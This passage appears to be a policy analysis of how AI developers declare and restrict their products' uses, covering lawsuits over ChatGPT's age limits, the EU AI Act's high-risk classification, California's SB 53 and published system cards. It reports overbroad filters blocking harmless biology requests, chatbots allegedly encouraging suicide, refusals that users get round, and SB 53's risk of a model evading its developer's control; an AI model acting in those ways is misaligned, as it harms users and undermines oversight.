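Among the parents of 12-year-olds with accounts, 82% knew at the time that their child was signing up, and 76% helped. Across the whole survey, 36% of parents said their child had joined before turning 13. Only 53% thought Facebook had a minimum age, and about a third of those thought it was just a recommendation. Most parents (78%) could think of circumstances in which it would be acceptable for their child to break a service's age rule.

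These are parents' own accounts, so they probably miss some children who joined in secret. The survey also cannot show how many more children would have joined without the rule, but it does show that many children used the service despite the ban. boyd and colleagues argued that COPPA had encouraged companies to exclude children instead of giving parents the control that Congress intended.

A false birth date can affect a child for years. A 10-year-old who claims to be 13 will appear to be 18 when they are actually 15, and will then lose any protection the service gives teenagers.

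Regulators have sometimes disregarded a company's claim that it has no young users. In 2019 Google agreed to settle a case over children's data on YouTube for $170 million. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and New York's attorney general, a Google employee had told an advertising company that YouTube had no users under 13, while Google was promoting the site to toy makers as popular with children. The regulators used the company's marketing and channels plainly made for children as evidence of what it knew, rather than relying on the age in YouTube's terms. YouTube then began requiring video makers to say whether their videos were for children, and stopped showing personalised advertisements on those that were.

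### The states' lawsuits over ChatGPT's age limit

On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states shared lawyers, and large parts of their complaints were the same. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, identify two main charges. The states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims, especially to parents, that its products were safe. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and without taking suitable steps to find out which users were children. Their examples of harm include encouraging suicide and giving dangerous medical advice, the subject of the Florida pastor's suit.

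The states cite the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings as evidence against OpenAI, describing them as part of a false appearance of safety. In the Raine case, OpenAI uses its age rules to argue that a teenager should not have been using ChatGPT as he did. A parent might reasonably read a 13+ rating as a promise that the product is suitable for a 13-year-old, so an age limit could reduce a company's liability for an injury while adding to its liability for deception under consumer-protection law.

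The Florida Attorney General alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in the state are under 13, a figure no court has tested. If it is right, OpenAI's minimum age worked much like Facebook's.

OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Fortune points out that all of the states' allegations may concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers. The states replied that it was far from clear that the current version was less dangerous. A later fix would not remove liability for earlier harm, but it could affect what changes a court orders.

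### Safeguards added since the first lawsuits

OpenAI and Character.AI have both changed how they treat young users since the families began to sue:

| Date | Company | Change |
|--|--|--|
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls let parents limit a teenager's use and receive some alerts |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | A model update aims to improve replies to people in distress |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | Under-18s can no longer hold open-ended conversations with its characters |
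| January 2026 | OpenAI | Age prediction estimates which accounts belong to under-18s |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT for Teens adds stronger protections on subjects such as suicide and sex |

The Raines' lawyers, Edelson PC, dismissed the optional parental controls as superficial. The firm objected that a teenager could still open an account without a parent's consent or proof of age, and that parents had to find the controls and switch them on. It also claimed that the controls did not alert parents when a child discussed suicide. Claims Journal, however, describes alerts for parents when the system judges that a teenager may be in distress. Even if the alerts work well, they cannot help a teenager whose parents have not linked an account.

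Age prediction solves part of that problem, because a false birth date alone no longer lets a child avoid the teenage protections. The software looks at signs such as the age a user gave, how long the account has existed and when the user is usually active. If it concludes the user is probably under 18, it applies the protections, which adults can remove by proving their age.

The software will still miss some users under 18 and wrongly flag some adults. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 users are under 18, and that the software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would miss 10 young users and flag 45 adults, who would make up a third of everyone flagged. OpenAI could catch more teenagers by lowering the threshold, but more adults would then have to prove their age or accept a restricted product.

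The October 2025 update is better evidence that the product itself improved. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI reported that clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. But OpenAI chose the conversations and decided what counted as a good answer, and the test did not measure whether fewer people came to harm.

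Character.AI chose to exclude young users from its main product and to check ages, having previously relied more on the age users gave. If the checks work, the exclusion is enforced. OpenAI has instead tried to justify serving teenagers by making a separate version for them. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, said in October 2026 that some of the protections in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as intended. It urged OpenAI to limit the chatbot to adults until the company could offer teenagers a safe product.

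A strict ban would also take ChatGPT away from teenagers who use it safely for schoolwork, and some teenagers in distress might move to a chatbot with weaker protections. The case for a ban therefore depends on how well the checks work and where excluded teenagers go.

### How much the lawsuits contributed

The timing suggests that the threat of liability led to at least some of these improvements. OpenAI described its plans for parental controls on the day the Raines sued and introduced them about a month later. OpenAI's terms had long included rules for young users, but those rules had not led it to offer parental controls.

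OpenAI faced other pressures at the same time. The case attracted worldwide publicity, the FTC opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September 2025, and grieving parents testified to the Senate that month. In October California passed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for dealing with suicidal users. OpenAI may already have been planning some changes. Since all of this happened within a few months, nobody can say how much of what OpenAI changed was due to the lawsuits alone.

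A company might avoid adding a safeguard for fear that a jury would treat it as an admission that the old design was unsafe. In most negligence cases, California courts do not let injured people use later repairs to prove fault. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court allowed such evidence in strict liability cases. It reasoned that a mass-market company would not leave a product dangerous just to avoid creating evidence, because it would then face more injuries and lawsuits. OpenAI's behaviour fits that reasoning, since it kept adding safeguards while the Raine case was pending.

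The states can also demand changes in a settlement. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by nearly every state. A similar agreement with OpenAI could require age checks or outside tests of ChatGPT for Teens, while a settlement with one family might require only a payment.

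## The EU AI Act and the exclusion of high-risk uses

In the European Union, a company's usage rules can affect its duties before its product goes on sale, whereas OpenAI's rules became important in court only after people had died. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes heavy duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and the classification often depends on the use the provider declares. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name.

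### How the declared purpose decides the category

An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a lift, that already needs an outside safety assessment, or because its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses. The list covers eight areas, including hiring, education, policing and elections.

Article 3(12) of the Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". Evidence of that purpose comes from the provider's instructions, advertising, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. The FDA can also look at a medical device's design and at what customers do with it, but the EU definition mentions only what the provider has written or said.

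Providers classify their own systems before putting them on sale, and national authorities can check the result. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment on 19 May, explain how to do this. A system is high-risk under the Act's list of high-risk uses only if its intended purpose includes a use on that list. It then counts as high-risk from the start, even if nobody has used it yet.

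### What a provider avoids by excluding a use

According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the duties that come with high-risk status include managing risks, controlling data quality, keeping technical documentation and records, informing the organisations that use the system, and providing for human oversight. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the requirements. For most uses on the list, including hiring, the provider does this assessment itself. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

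Many of these duties apply to the product as well as its paperwork. The provider of a hiring system must use data that represents the people the system will be used to assess, and reach a suitable level of accuracy. The provider must also state that accuracy in the instructions and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups. A company that accepts high-risk status therefore has to do much of the work that earned coverage requires.

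A provider must also assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, but only if its system is high-risk. A company that successfully excludes hiring from its chatbot's purpose therefore has no duty under these rules to consider whether employers will use it for hiring anyway.

### When a customer changes the purpose

Under Article 25, a customer who changes a system's declared purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk takes on the provider's duties. So does a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

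The law firm DLA Piper (2026) applies this to tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. It argues that users define a multi-purpose tool's intended purpose by choosing what to do with it, so a user who chooses a high-risk use may become responsible as a provider. This reading is sensible when the original provider has clearly ruled out that use. It is harder to defend when the provider has advertised the tool for almost any office task, because Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose by what the provider communicates.

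An employer that becomes a provider in this way may be unable to meet the law's requirements. A small firm that uses a chatbot to rank job applicants, for example, has no access to the training data and probably no staff who can test the model for bias. Article 25 normally requires the original provider, which is best placed to help, to supply information and technical access. However, the original provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified, even in a single sentence, that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

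It is also unclear when ordinary use of a chatbot changes its purpose. An employer who builds a recruitment tool on top of a chatbot has probably changed its purpose. A manager who pastes ten CVs into a chatbot one afternoon may not think they have. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### The Council's 2022 exception

The EU considered a more explicit exception while drafting the Act. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no special rules for general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many tasks. In December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopted a version that would have applied many of the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that customers might use in a high-risk way.

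A provider could avoid those requirements by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions or other information supplied with the system. The Council required providers to make this exclusion in good faith, and did not allow it if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. It also required providers that learned of misuse to take proportionate steps to prevent more of it.

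Under a strict reading, these conditions would have made the exception of little use to the makers of popular chatbots. A company that sells a chatbot to thousands of employers has good reason to expect some of them to use it on job applications. But an authority would have had to judge what the company believed, and the company held most of the evidence. In April 2023, a group of AI researchers and policy experts argued that a standard legal disclaimer should not release the developers of general-purpose AI from responsibility, because that would leave the risks with smaller companies that could do little about them.

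The final Act dropped the exception. It separates general-purpose models, such as the GPT models behind ChatGPT, from the systems that companies build with them. The high-risk rules apply to the systems. Model developers have separate duties, mainly about documentation and copyright, with extra safety duties for the most capable models.

Legal scholars warned that providers could still avoid high-risk status in a similar way under the final Act. That status still depended on the provider's own account of the system's purpose, and providers still benefited under Article 25 from ruling out high-risk uses. The final text also omitted the Council's conditions about good faith and known misuse. In those respects, an exclusion might have been easier to rely on under the final Act than under the text that critics had attacked.

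### What counts as an exclusion under the 2026 draft

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines covers general-purpose systems and others with several purposes. Under it, if a provider presents a system as useful across a wide range of settings and does not consistently limit or exclude high-risk uses, authorities should treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. The Commission says this applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

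Authorities would look at the instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, advertising, sales materials and technical documentation together. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. A provider has to describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials.

This is easier to enforce than a test of good faith, because an inspector can compare the terms of service with the company's website without knowing what its managers believed. It also removes the advantage of being vague. Under the draft, a provider that says only that its assistant can help with any task at work would have declared a purpose that includes hiring.

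Requiring human review does not remove a use from the intended purpose either. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 forbids customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as employment, education and credit. Under the Commission's draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose is on the list of high-risk uses, though it can help show that the system does only a minor task. A rule like OpenAI's may protect applicants, but it does not exclude hiring, because it still allows the chatbot to help choose among them.

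The draft is less clear about a provider whose customers ignore its consistent documents. Foreseeable use counts heavily against a provider that has presented its system broadly, but paragraph 12 does not cover a provider that excludes hiring in all its documents and then learns that thousands of employers are using the system for it. The Council's 2022 text would have required the provider to act on that knowledge.

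In the earlier hypothetical cost comparison, the draft could raise the cost of a bare disclaimer from $1.4 million to $4.9 million if authorities and courts came to largely disregard such disclaimers. A consistent exclusion might keep its legal effect, but the developer would have to stop advertising the excluded use. Even if that reduced revenue by 10%, the exclusion would cost $3 million, so the developer would have reason to replace a bare disclaimer with a consistent exclusion, but not to pay $5 million for testing.

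### One chatbot and three ways to exclude hiring

Suppose a company sells a general office chatbot to European employers. The chatbot can read CVs and rank applicants, but the company has never tested whether the rankings are fair. Ranking applicants is one of the clearest high-risk uses in the European Commission's draft, even if a recruiter can overrule the ranking, because a low rank can keep someone from getting an interview.

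The company could exclude hiring in three ways:

| What the company does | Likely category under the draft | What happens when an employer asks for a ranking |
|--|--|--|
| Forbids hiring in its terms, but shows the chatbot ranking CVs in an advert | High-risk | The chatbot ranks the applicants, and the company has a provider's duties |
| Excludes hiring in its terms, manuals, adverts and sales talks | Probably not high-risk | The chatbot ranks the applicants, and the employer may take on a provider's duties |
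| Does all of this and makes the chatbot refuse to score or rank applicants | Not high-risk, with a stronger case | The chatbot refuses, unless the employer finds a way round the block |

If the company keeps advertising the chatbot for hiring, it will have the duties of a high-risk provider from the date they apply, including testing and documenting the chatbot for that use. To avoid these duties, it would have to stop promoting the chatbot for hiring.

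If the company only makes its documents consistent, the effect depends on its customers. Some employers may never think of using the chatbot for hiring once the adverts stop suggesting it, and a large employer's lawyers may forbid it. But if most employers keep using it for hiring, the company has only narrowed its stated scope. Applicants still face an untested ranking, and hundreds of employers are now legally responsible for duties that one company could have met for all of them.

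Blocking the task should reduce use, and the company can check whether it does by counting refused requests and testing how easily people get round the block. But the block does not make the chatbot fairer, and it can stop harmless requests too. Under the draft, a tool that helps a candidate adapt a CV to a vacancy is not high-risk, because the candidate controls it and is the only one who receives the advice. The chatbot would have to distinguish that request from an employer's question about how well the same CV fits the same job. An employer could also pretend to be the candidate.

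### A chatbot that refuses to give voting advice

The list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to influence an election or how people vote. The European Commission says a general-purpose system falls outside this category if it has sufficient safeguards. For example, a chatbot can clearly reply that it cannot give voting advice, or it can give only neutral facts, such as when and where to vote.

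By contrast, the draft treats an AI system as high-risk if it asks people about their political views and recommends the closest party. A general chatbot can do the same if a user asks. In October 2025, before a national election, the Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots on voter profiles and found that they put one of the same two parties first in more than half of cases. The authority called on chatbot companies to prevent people from using their products for voting advice.

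The draft does not settle whether a chatbot without such a safeguard is high-risk. The Commission says that a system must be directed towards influencing voters, "not merely be incidentally capable of it". The provider of a general chatbot could therefore argue that it never intended to influence anyone. But under paragraph 12, a broadly presented system covers high-risk uses unless the provider consistently excludes them. The two statements are compatible if voting advice counts as one of the purposes of an unrestricted general chatbot, but the Commission does not say so plainly.

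*Intentionality Unlocked*, a response from the civil-society group European Partnership for Democracy, reads the draft as covering chatbots that lack a safeguard. The group welcomes this but calls the point "somewhat buried" and asks the Commission to say which safeguards would be sufficient. This matters because refusals can be unreliable. For example, a chatbot might decline to name a party when a user asks directly, then rank the parties' policies against the user's views a few messages later.

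The European Partnership for Democracy also objects that the draft's high-risk category leaves out systems that only analyse and present information about the public, for instance for research. It points out that a campaign can use the same analysis to target adverts at particular voters. It wants the classification to depend on where the output goes, so that a company could not avoid the category by describing its purpose as informing people.

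### Describing a smaller task

A provider whose system belongs to a listed area can still avoid high-risk status by showing that the system does only a limited task. Article 6(3) exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions, or prepare for someone else's assessment. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, for example by predicting how well they will do a job.

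The European Commission's draft draws fine distinctions in its hiring examples. A tool that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications chosen by a recruiter is exempt, but a tool that chooses the qualifications itself is high-risk, because those choices affect who can get the job. Software that sorts the contents of CVs into a searchable database is exempt, while software that scores the CVs is high-risk.

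These exemptions spare harmless tools, such as interview schedulers, from expensive duties. They also give providers a reason to understate what their software does. The Commission tries to prevent this by judging connected systems together. A provider could not split a hiring product into separate parts for extracting skills, comparing them with the vacancy and sorting the results, and then claim that each part does only a small task.

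A provider that uses the exemption must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can investigate the classification, order the provider to comply, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. A provider that instead keeps its system off the list by excluding the listed uses does not have to register it under this procedure, so outsiders may find a doubtful exclusion harder to spot than a doubtful exemption.

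### The draft's status and the delay

The guidelines will not bind anyone even in their final form, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. In its *AI Act Update* (2026) for clients, the law firm Skadden still expects them to influence how authorities interpret the Act and whom they investigate. A company that relied on a bare disclaimer could challenge paragraph 12 in court. It might argue that the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider specified, and that it had not specified hiring. The Commission could answer that Article 3(12) expressly counts promotional materials. That argument is strong where a provider's adverts contradict its terms, but weaker where the provider has only described its product in general language.

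The Commission was late with its draft guidelines on high-risk AI. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the draft was originally due in February 2026. The European Partnership for Democracy expected the final version by the end of the year. It had apparently not appeared by 24 November, when Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, described the Commission's continuing work on the high-risk rules, including a draft form that some organisations will use to assess how a high-risk system affects people's rights.

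An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus also postponed the duties. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that industry got the detailed guidance it had asked for just as the EU was postponing the rules that the guidance explains.

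The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The law presumes that a company following the official standards complies with the matching requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Companies could fairly complain that they did not know how much testing would be enough. But the delay also lets a company advertise an untested chatbot for use in hiring until December 2027 without breaking the high-risk rules, although discrimination and data protection laws still apply.

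No one can yet measure whether paragraph 12 changes what providers write or do. A useful check would be to compare a provider's adverts, terms and refusal rates before and after the duties take effect.

### The model documentation form

The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, include a separate requirement for developers to document the tasks they intend a model to perform, the kinds of system that companies can build it into, and any acceptable-use policy. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, to help developers comply with these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

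The code includes a Model Documentation Form. A developer can fill in the section on intended uses by describing either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts or prohibits. It can supply its acceptable-use policy or state that it has none. The form also covers the model's design, training data and energy use, but has no field for how people actually use the model. Developers give some of this information to companies that build on the model and the rest to regulators on request. They do not have to publish the form.

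A developer could therefore complete the section on uses with a short list of exclusions. A company that wanted to build a hiring tool would not learn from that list whether the developer had ever tested the model for hiring.

Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories argue that the most demanding duties for general-purpose models rest on developers' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example by checking evaluation results. They are mainly concerned with dangerous capabilities, but verification would also help with declared uses.

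### Licences that leave out EU users

Some developers exclude places instead of uses. Meta's acceptable-use policy for Llama 4 withholds the licence for its multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, from people who live in the EU and companies with their main place of business there. Both released versions of Llama 4 are multimodal, so the exclusion covers both. Meta used the same wording for the image models in Llama 3.2 in 2024, but still licensed the text-only versions to Europeans. The licences for some of the Chinese company Tencent's Hunyuan models do not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

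Meta's treatment of Llama 4 in Europe is closer to withdrawal than to scope narrowing. Meta refused European developers permission to use the model at all, rather than offering it to them and telling them not to use it for hiring, and gave up whatever it might have gained from them. As with OpenAI's CLIP, some people may run a downloaded copy anyway. But a European company that ignored the terms would risk a lawsuit, so most established businesses have good reason to obey.

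When Meta announced in 2024 that it would withhold its multimodal models from the EU, it blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The AI Act was probably not its main reason, since its dispute with regulators at the time was mostly about whether privacy law allowed it to train models on Europeans' posts. The exclusion is therefore weak evidence about how developers respond to rules on documentation or high-risk uses.

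Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a developer can clearly exclude the EU market, including the use of its model in products for that market. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider, and the company would have to document the model even though it did not train it.

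Meta's exclusion is narrower than that, because it does not apply to the end users of products that contain its models. Meta lets an American company build a recruitment tool on Llama 4 and sell it to employers in Spain, but does not let a Spanish start-up build the same tool. Employers could therefore still use a Llama model to assess Spanish applicants' CVs, and once the high-risk rules apply, the American company would have to show that its tool was fit for that purpose.

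## California's SB 53 and the declared uses of frontier models

California's SB 53 also requires developers to state what their AI models are for, but much less depends on that statement than under the EU's high-risk rules. The California law allows a developer to name hiring as an intended use without having tested the model on any job applications.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. An analysis by the California State Assembly calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch".

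### What developers must publish

SB 53 applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Under the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), every report must include the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, the developer's website and a way to contact the developer.

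The law does not define a supported language or an intended use. A developer could count a language as supported because its app has menus in that language, because the model can answer in it, or because the company has checked those answers for safety. The developer does not have to specify in its report which of these it means.

Large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. In each transparency report, they must summarise their assessments of those risks, the results, the part outside evaluators played and any other steps taken under the framework. A developer can include all of this in a system card, the long document about tests and safeguards that AI companies often publish with a new model.

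Anyone can read these reports. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts this with the EU AI Act, under which developers disclose similar information to regulators. OpenAI asks EU customers who want its model documentation to request it through a form.

Developers may redact a report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years. Developers are unlikely to redact a list of languages, but they could redact much of what they learned about a model's ability to help with weapons.

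### Penalties and false statements

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about a frontier model's catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them. It also bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that tests carefully and still underestimates a danger should therefore be exempt, but one that sincerely believes its model is harmless without good reason may not be.

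SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk does not extend to claims about languages or intended uses in general. If a large developer listed Albanian as supported even though its own tests showed that the model often gave unsafe answers in Albanian, it would not break the ban unless the claim also misled people about a catastrophic risk. California could still use its general laws against deceptive advertising, because SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place.

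A large developer that fails to publish a compliant report, makes a false statement, or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. Smaller frontier developers must publish the same basic information about languages and uses, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

Within weeks, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, Fortune (2026) reported in February. The dispute arose from the model's capabilities rather than its declared use. Sam Altman had said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's own classification. OpenAI disputed the accusation and said it was confident it had complied.

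### Why a narrow declaration does not shrink the risk assessment

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

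None of this depends on the model's intended use. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, declaring that it is only for office work does not remove the risk or the developer's duty to assess it. Under the EU's high-risk rules, by contrast, excluding a use can remove the duty to assess it.

Developers can measure this kind of risk regardless of what their terms allow. Before SB 53 became law, Anthropic ran controlled trials of how much its models helped people plan and acquire biological weapons (Anthropic, 2025). Participants with only basic internet resources scored 25%, while those who also had a version of Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, each with a margin of 13 percentage points. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 with stronger protections. Terms that prohibit making weapons would not have changed the scores, because the trials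 measured what the model could do.

OpenAI has also classified a model by abilities that its customers would not normally see. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that customers get the model at a low reasoning-effort setting, which makes its answers quicker. OpenAI still placed the model in the "High" category for cybersecurity because of how well it did in tests at a much higher setting. The company added the safeguards for that category, although it could have argued that the product it was selling was less dangerous than the one it had tested.

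Large developers still have a lot of freedom because they write their own frameworks and choose their own thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts biological and chemical risks into three tiers. A model reaches the middle tier if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. Deciding what counts as meaningful takes judgement. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out, but SB 53 does not require every developer to be this cautious.

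Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an example of how much judgement can matter. Anthropic tested how well a version of the model without refusals could run political influence campaigns, and it scored in the range for a higher risk tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. Those are good reasons for doubt, but readers depend on the company to decide when a bad result counts. (Influence campaigns are not among the catastrophic risks in SB 53, though Anthropic assesses them anyway.)

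The definition also leaves out most harms that declared uses could affect. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to one person at a time, or unsafe answers in Bengali, would seldom cause a single incident with more than 50 victims. For these ordinary uses, the law requires developers only to state languages, uses and restrictions.

### What changed in the developers' documents

One footnote in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 Instant, published in May 2026, covers several of the items that SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI tells people to use the model in accordance with its usage policies and terms, but doesn't say which tasks the model suits. The footnote also includes how to contact the company and a link to a list of languages that ChatGPT supports. The link's address is for a help page about changing ChatGPT's language setting, so the list probably covers the app's menus and may have little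 to do with the languages in which OpenAI tested the model.

The footnote is easy to miss because OpenAI attached it to a sentence about older models' test scores. SB 53 requires developers to publish the transparency report "clearly and conspicuously", but does not specify how prominent each item in it must be. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a separate "Safety and Security Model Report" as the company's transparency report under SB 53, with further details in its system cards. The footnote may therefore not be OpenAI's only declaration of the model's uses, but it is the one that a reader of the system card would find.

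Anthropic described its models' intended uses the same way before and after the law. Its website summarizes each Claude model, with a field for acceptable uses. In June 2025 the entry for Claude 4 was "See our Usage Policy", and the entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5 was identical when Anthropic (2026) updated the page in October. Neither summary has a field for languages. The newer one also lacks four fields that the earlier one had: where customers can get the model, how to build it into software, how recent its knowledge is, and what hardware and software Anthropic used to develop it.

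| Document | Intended uses | Supported languages | Safety tests by language | Restrictions |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Claude 4 summary, June 2025 | Link to the Usage Policy | No field | None mentioned | Usage Policy, with stronger protections for Opus 4 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant card, May 2026 | Uses that follow OpenAI's policies | Link to ChatGPT's languages | No separate section | OpenAI's policies and terms, with biology and cybersecurity safeguards |
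| Claude Fable 5.1 card, September 2026 | Link to the Usage Policy | Calls Claude "multilingual" | No separate section | Usage Policy, with blocks on some biology and cybersecurity tasks |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 summary, October 2026 | Link to the Usage Policy | No field | None mentioned | Usage Policy, with filters for chemical and biological weapons |

A company may have tested in other languages even if its card has no separate section on them. OpenAI based its hardest safety tests on real conversations, which may include many languages, and Anthropic's general safety results may also cover several. Before releasing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers who together spoke 45 languages, according to its submission in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. But a tester who speaks Bengali may not have tested the model in Bengali, and a Bengali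 speaker cannot tell from an overall score how safe the model's answers in Bengali will be.

Anthropic warns in the Fable 5.1 card that Claude's quality varies by language. The card also includes two multilingual tests of general knowledge, one designed for India. These tests could help a customer choose a model for Hindi or Tamil, but a model that answers exam questions correctly in a language can still fail to refuse dangerous requests in it.

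Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI narrowed its declared uses. Anthropic's descriptions stayed vague, and OpenAI's became more ambitious. In April 2026, OpenAI described GPT-5.5 as "designed for complex, real-world work", such as writing code, researching online and creating documents. In September, it added an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that describes "dots", always-on agents "built to handle everything".

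SB 53 gives developers little reason to narrow the uses they declare, because declaring more uses adds no duties. By contrast, a drug company that wanted to add use in children to a drug's label had to support the claim with evidence. Under SB 53, a developer can describe its model's uses in general terms, without testing each use or risking lost sales by excluding some.

This comparison covers only two companies. Both had published detailed documents voluntarily before SB 53 and signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, so they were preparing for more than one set of rules. Their documents are good evidence of what well-advised companies now publish, but it is hard to infer SB 53's effect from them. A company that lets anyone download its models might choose differently, because it has more reason to make other developers responsible for testing. Meta, for example, listed twelve supported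 languages for Llama 4 before SB 53 became law.

### Restrictions that Anthropic enforces

The blocks Anthropic has built into its products are more informative than its general statements about use. *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the model Anthropic released in November 2026, says safeguards check for risky questions about cybersecurity and biology. A less capable Claude model often answers flagged questions instead. Scientists and security professionals can apply for looser safeguards if the blocks interfere with legitimate work.

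Restricting a model's use differs from narrowing its stated scope because it changes what people can do with the model. It can also block harmless uses. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "(sometimes comically) broad" range of biology questions sent Fable 5 users to an older model. Anthropic acknowledges in the Fable 5.1 card that its filters still block some harmless requests, though it says they make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch. It also decided to let all Fable 5.1 users look for security flaws in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards had restricted.

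Fable 5 also came with safeguards against requests to help develop frontier AI models. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows that the company revised its account of these safeguards two days after the release. According to thezvi, Anthropic did not want rivals to use Fable 5 for advanced machine learning that could help them train frontier models. Such a restriction may reduce risk, but it can also protect the company from competition, and readers would not be able to tell from a list of restrictions how much each reason mattered.

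Anthropic could show how well its blocks work by publishing how many requests they stop and what share of those were harmless. It already keeps data from Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring. SB 53 does not require the company to publish these figures. The law probably did not lead Anthropic to start restricting its models, since it had already released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025.

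### Declared uses and actual use

The companies describe what people do with their models more specifically than they describe the models' intended uses. In the system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI named writing, coding and health as three of ChatGPT's most common uses. The footnote in the GPT-5.5 Instant card does not include this information.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, gives more detailed figures on messages from consumer accounts. By mid-2025, more than 70% of the messages were unrelated to work, and only about 4% were about programming. The study left out business accounts and software that other companies build on OpenAI's models, where work and coding are probably more common. It also predates GPT-5.5. Still, it suggests that a description such as "complex, real-world work" leaves out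 much of what ordinary users do.

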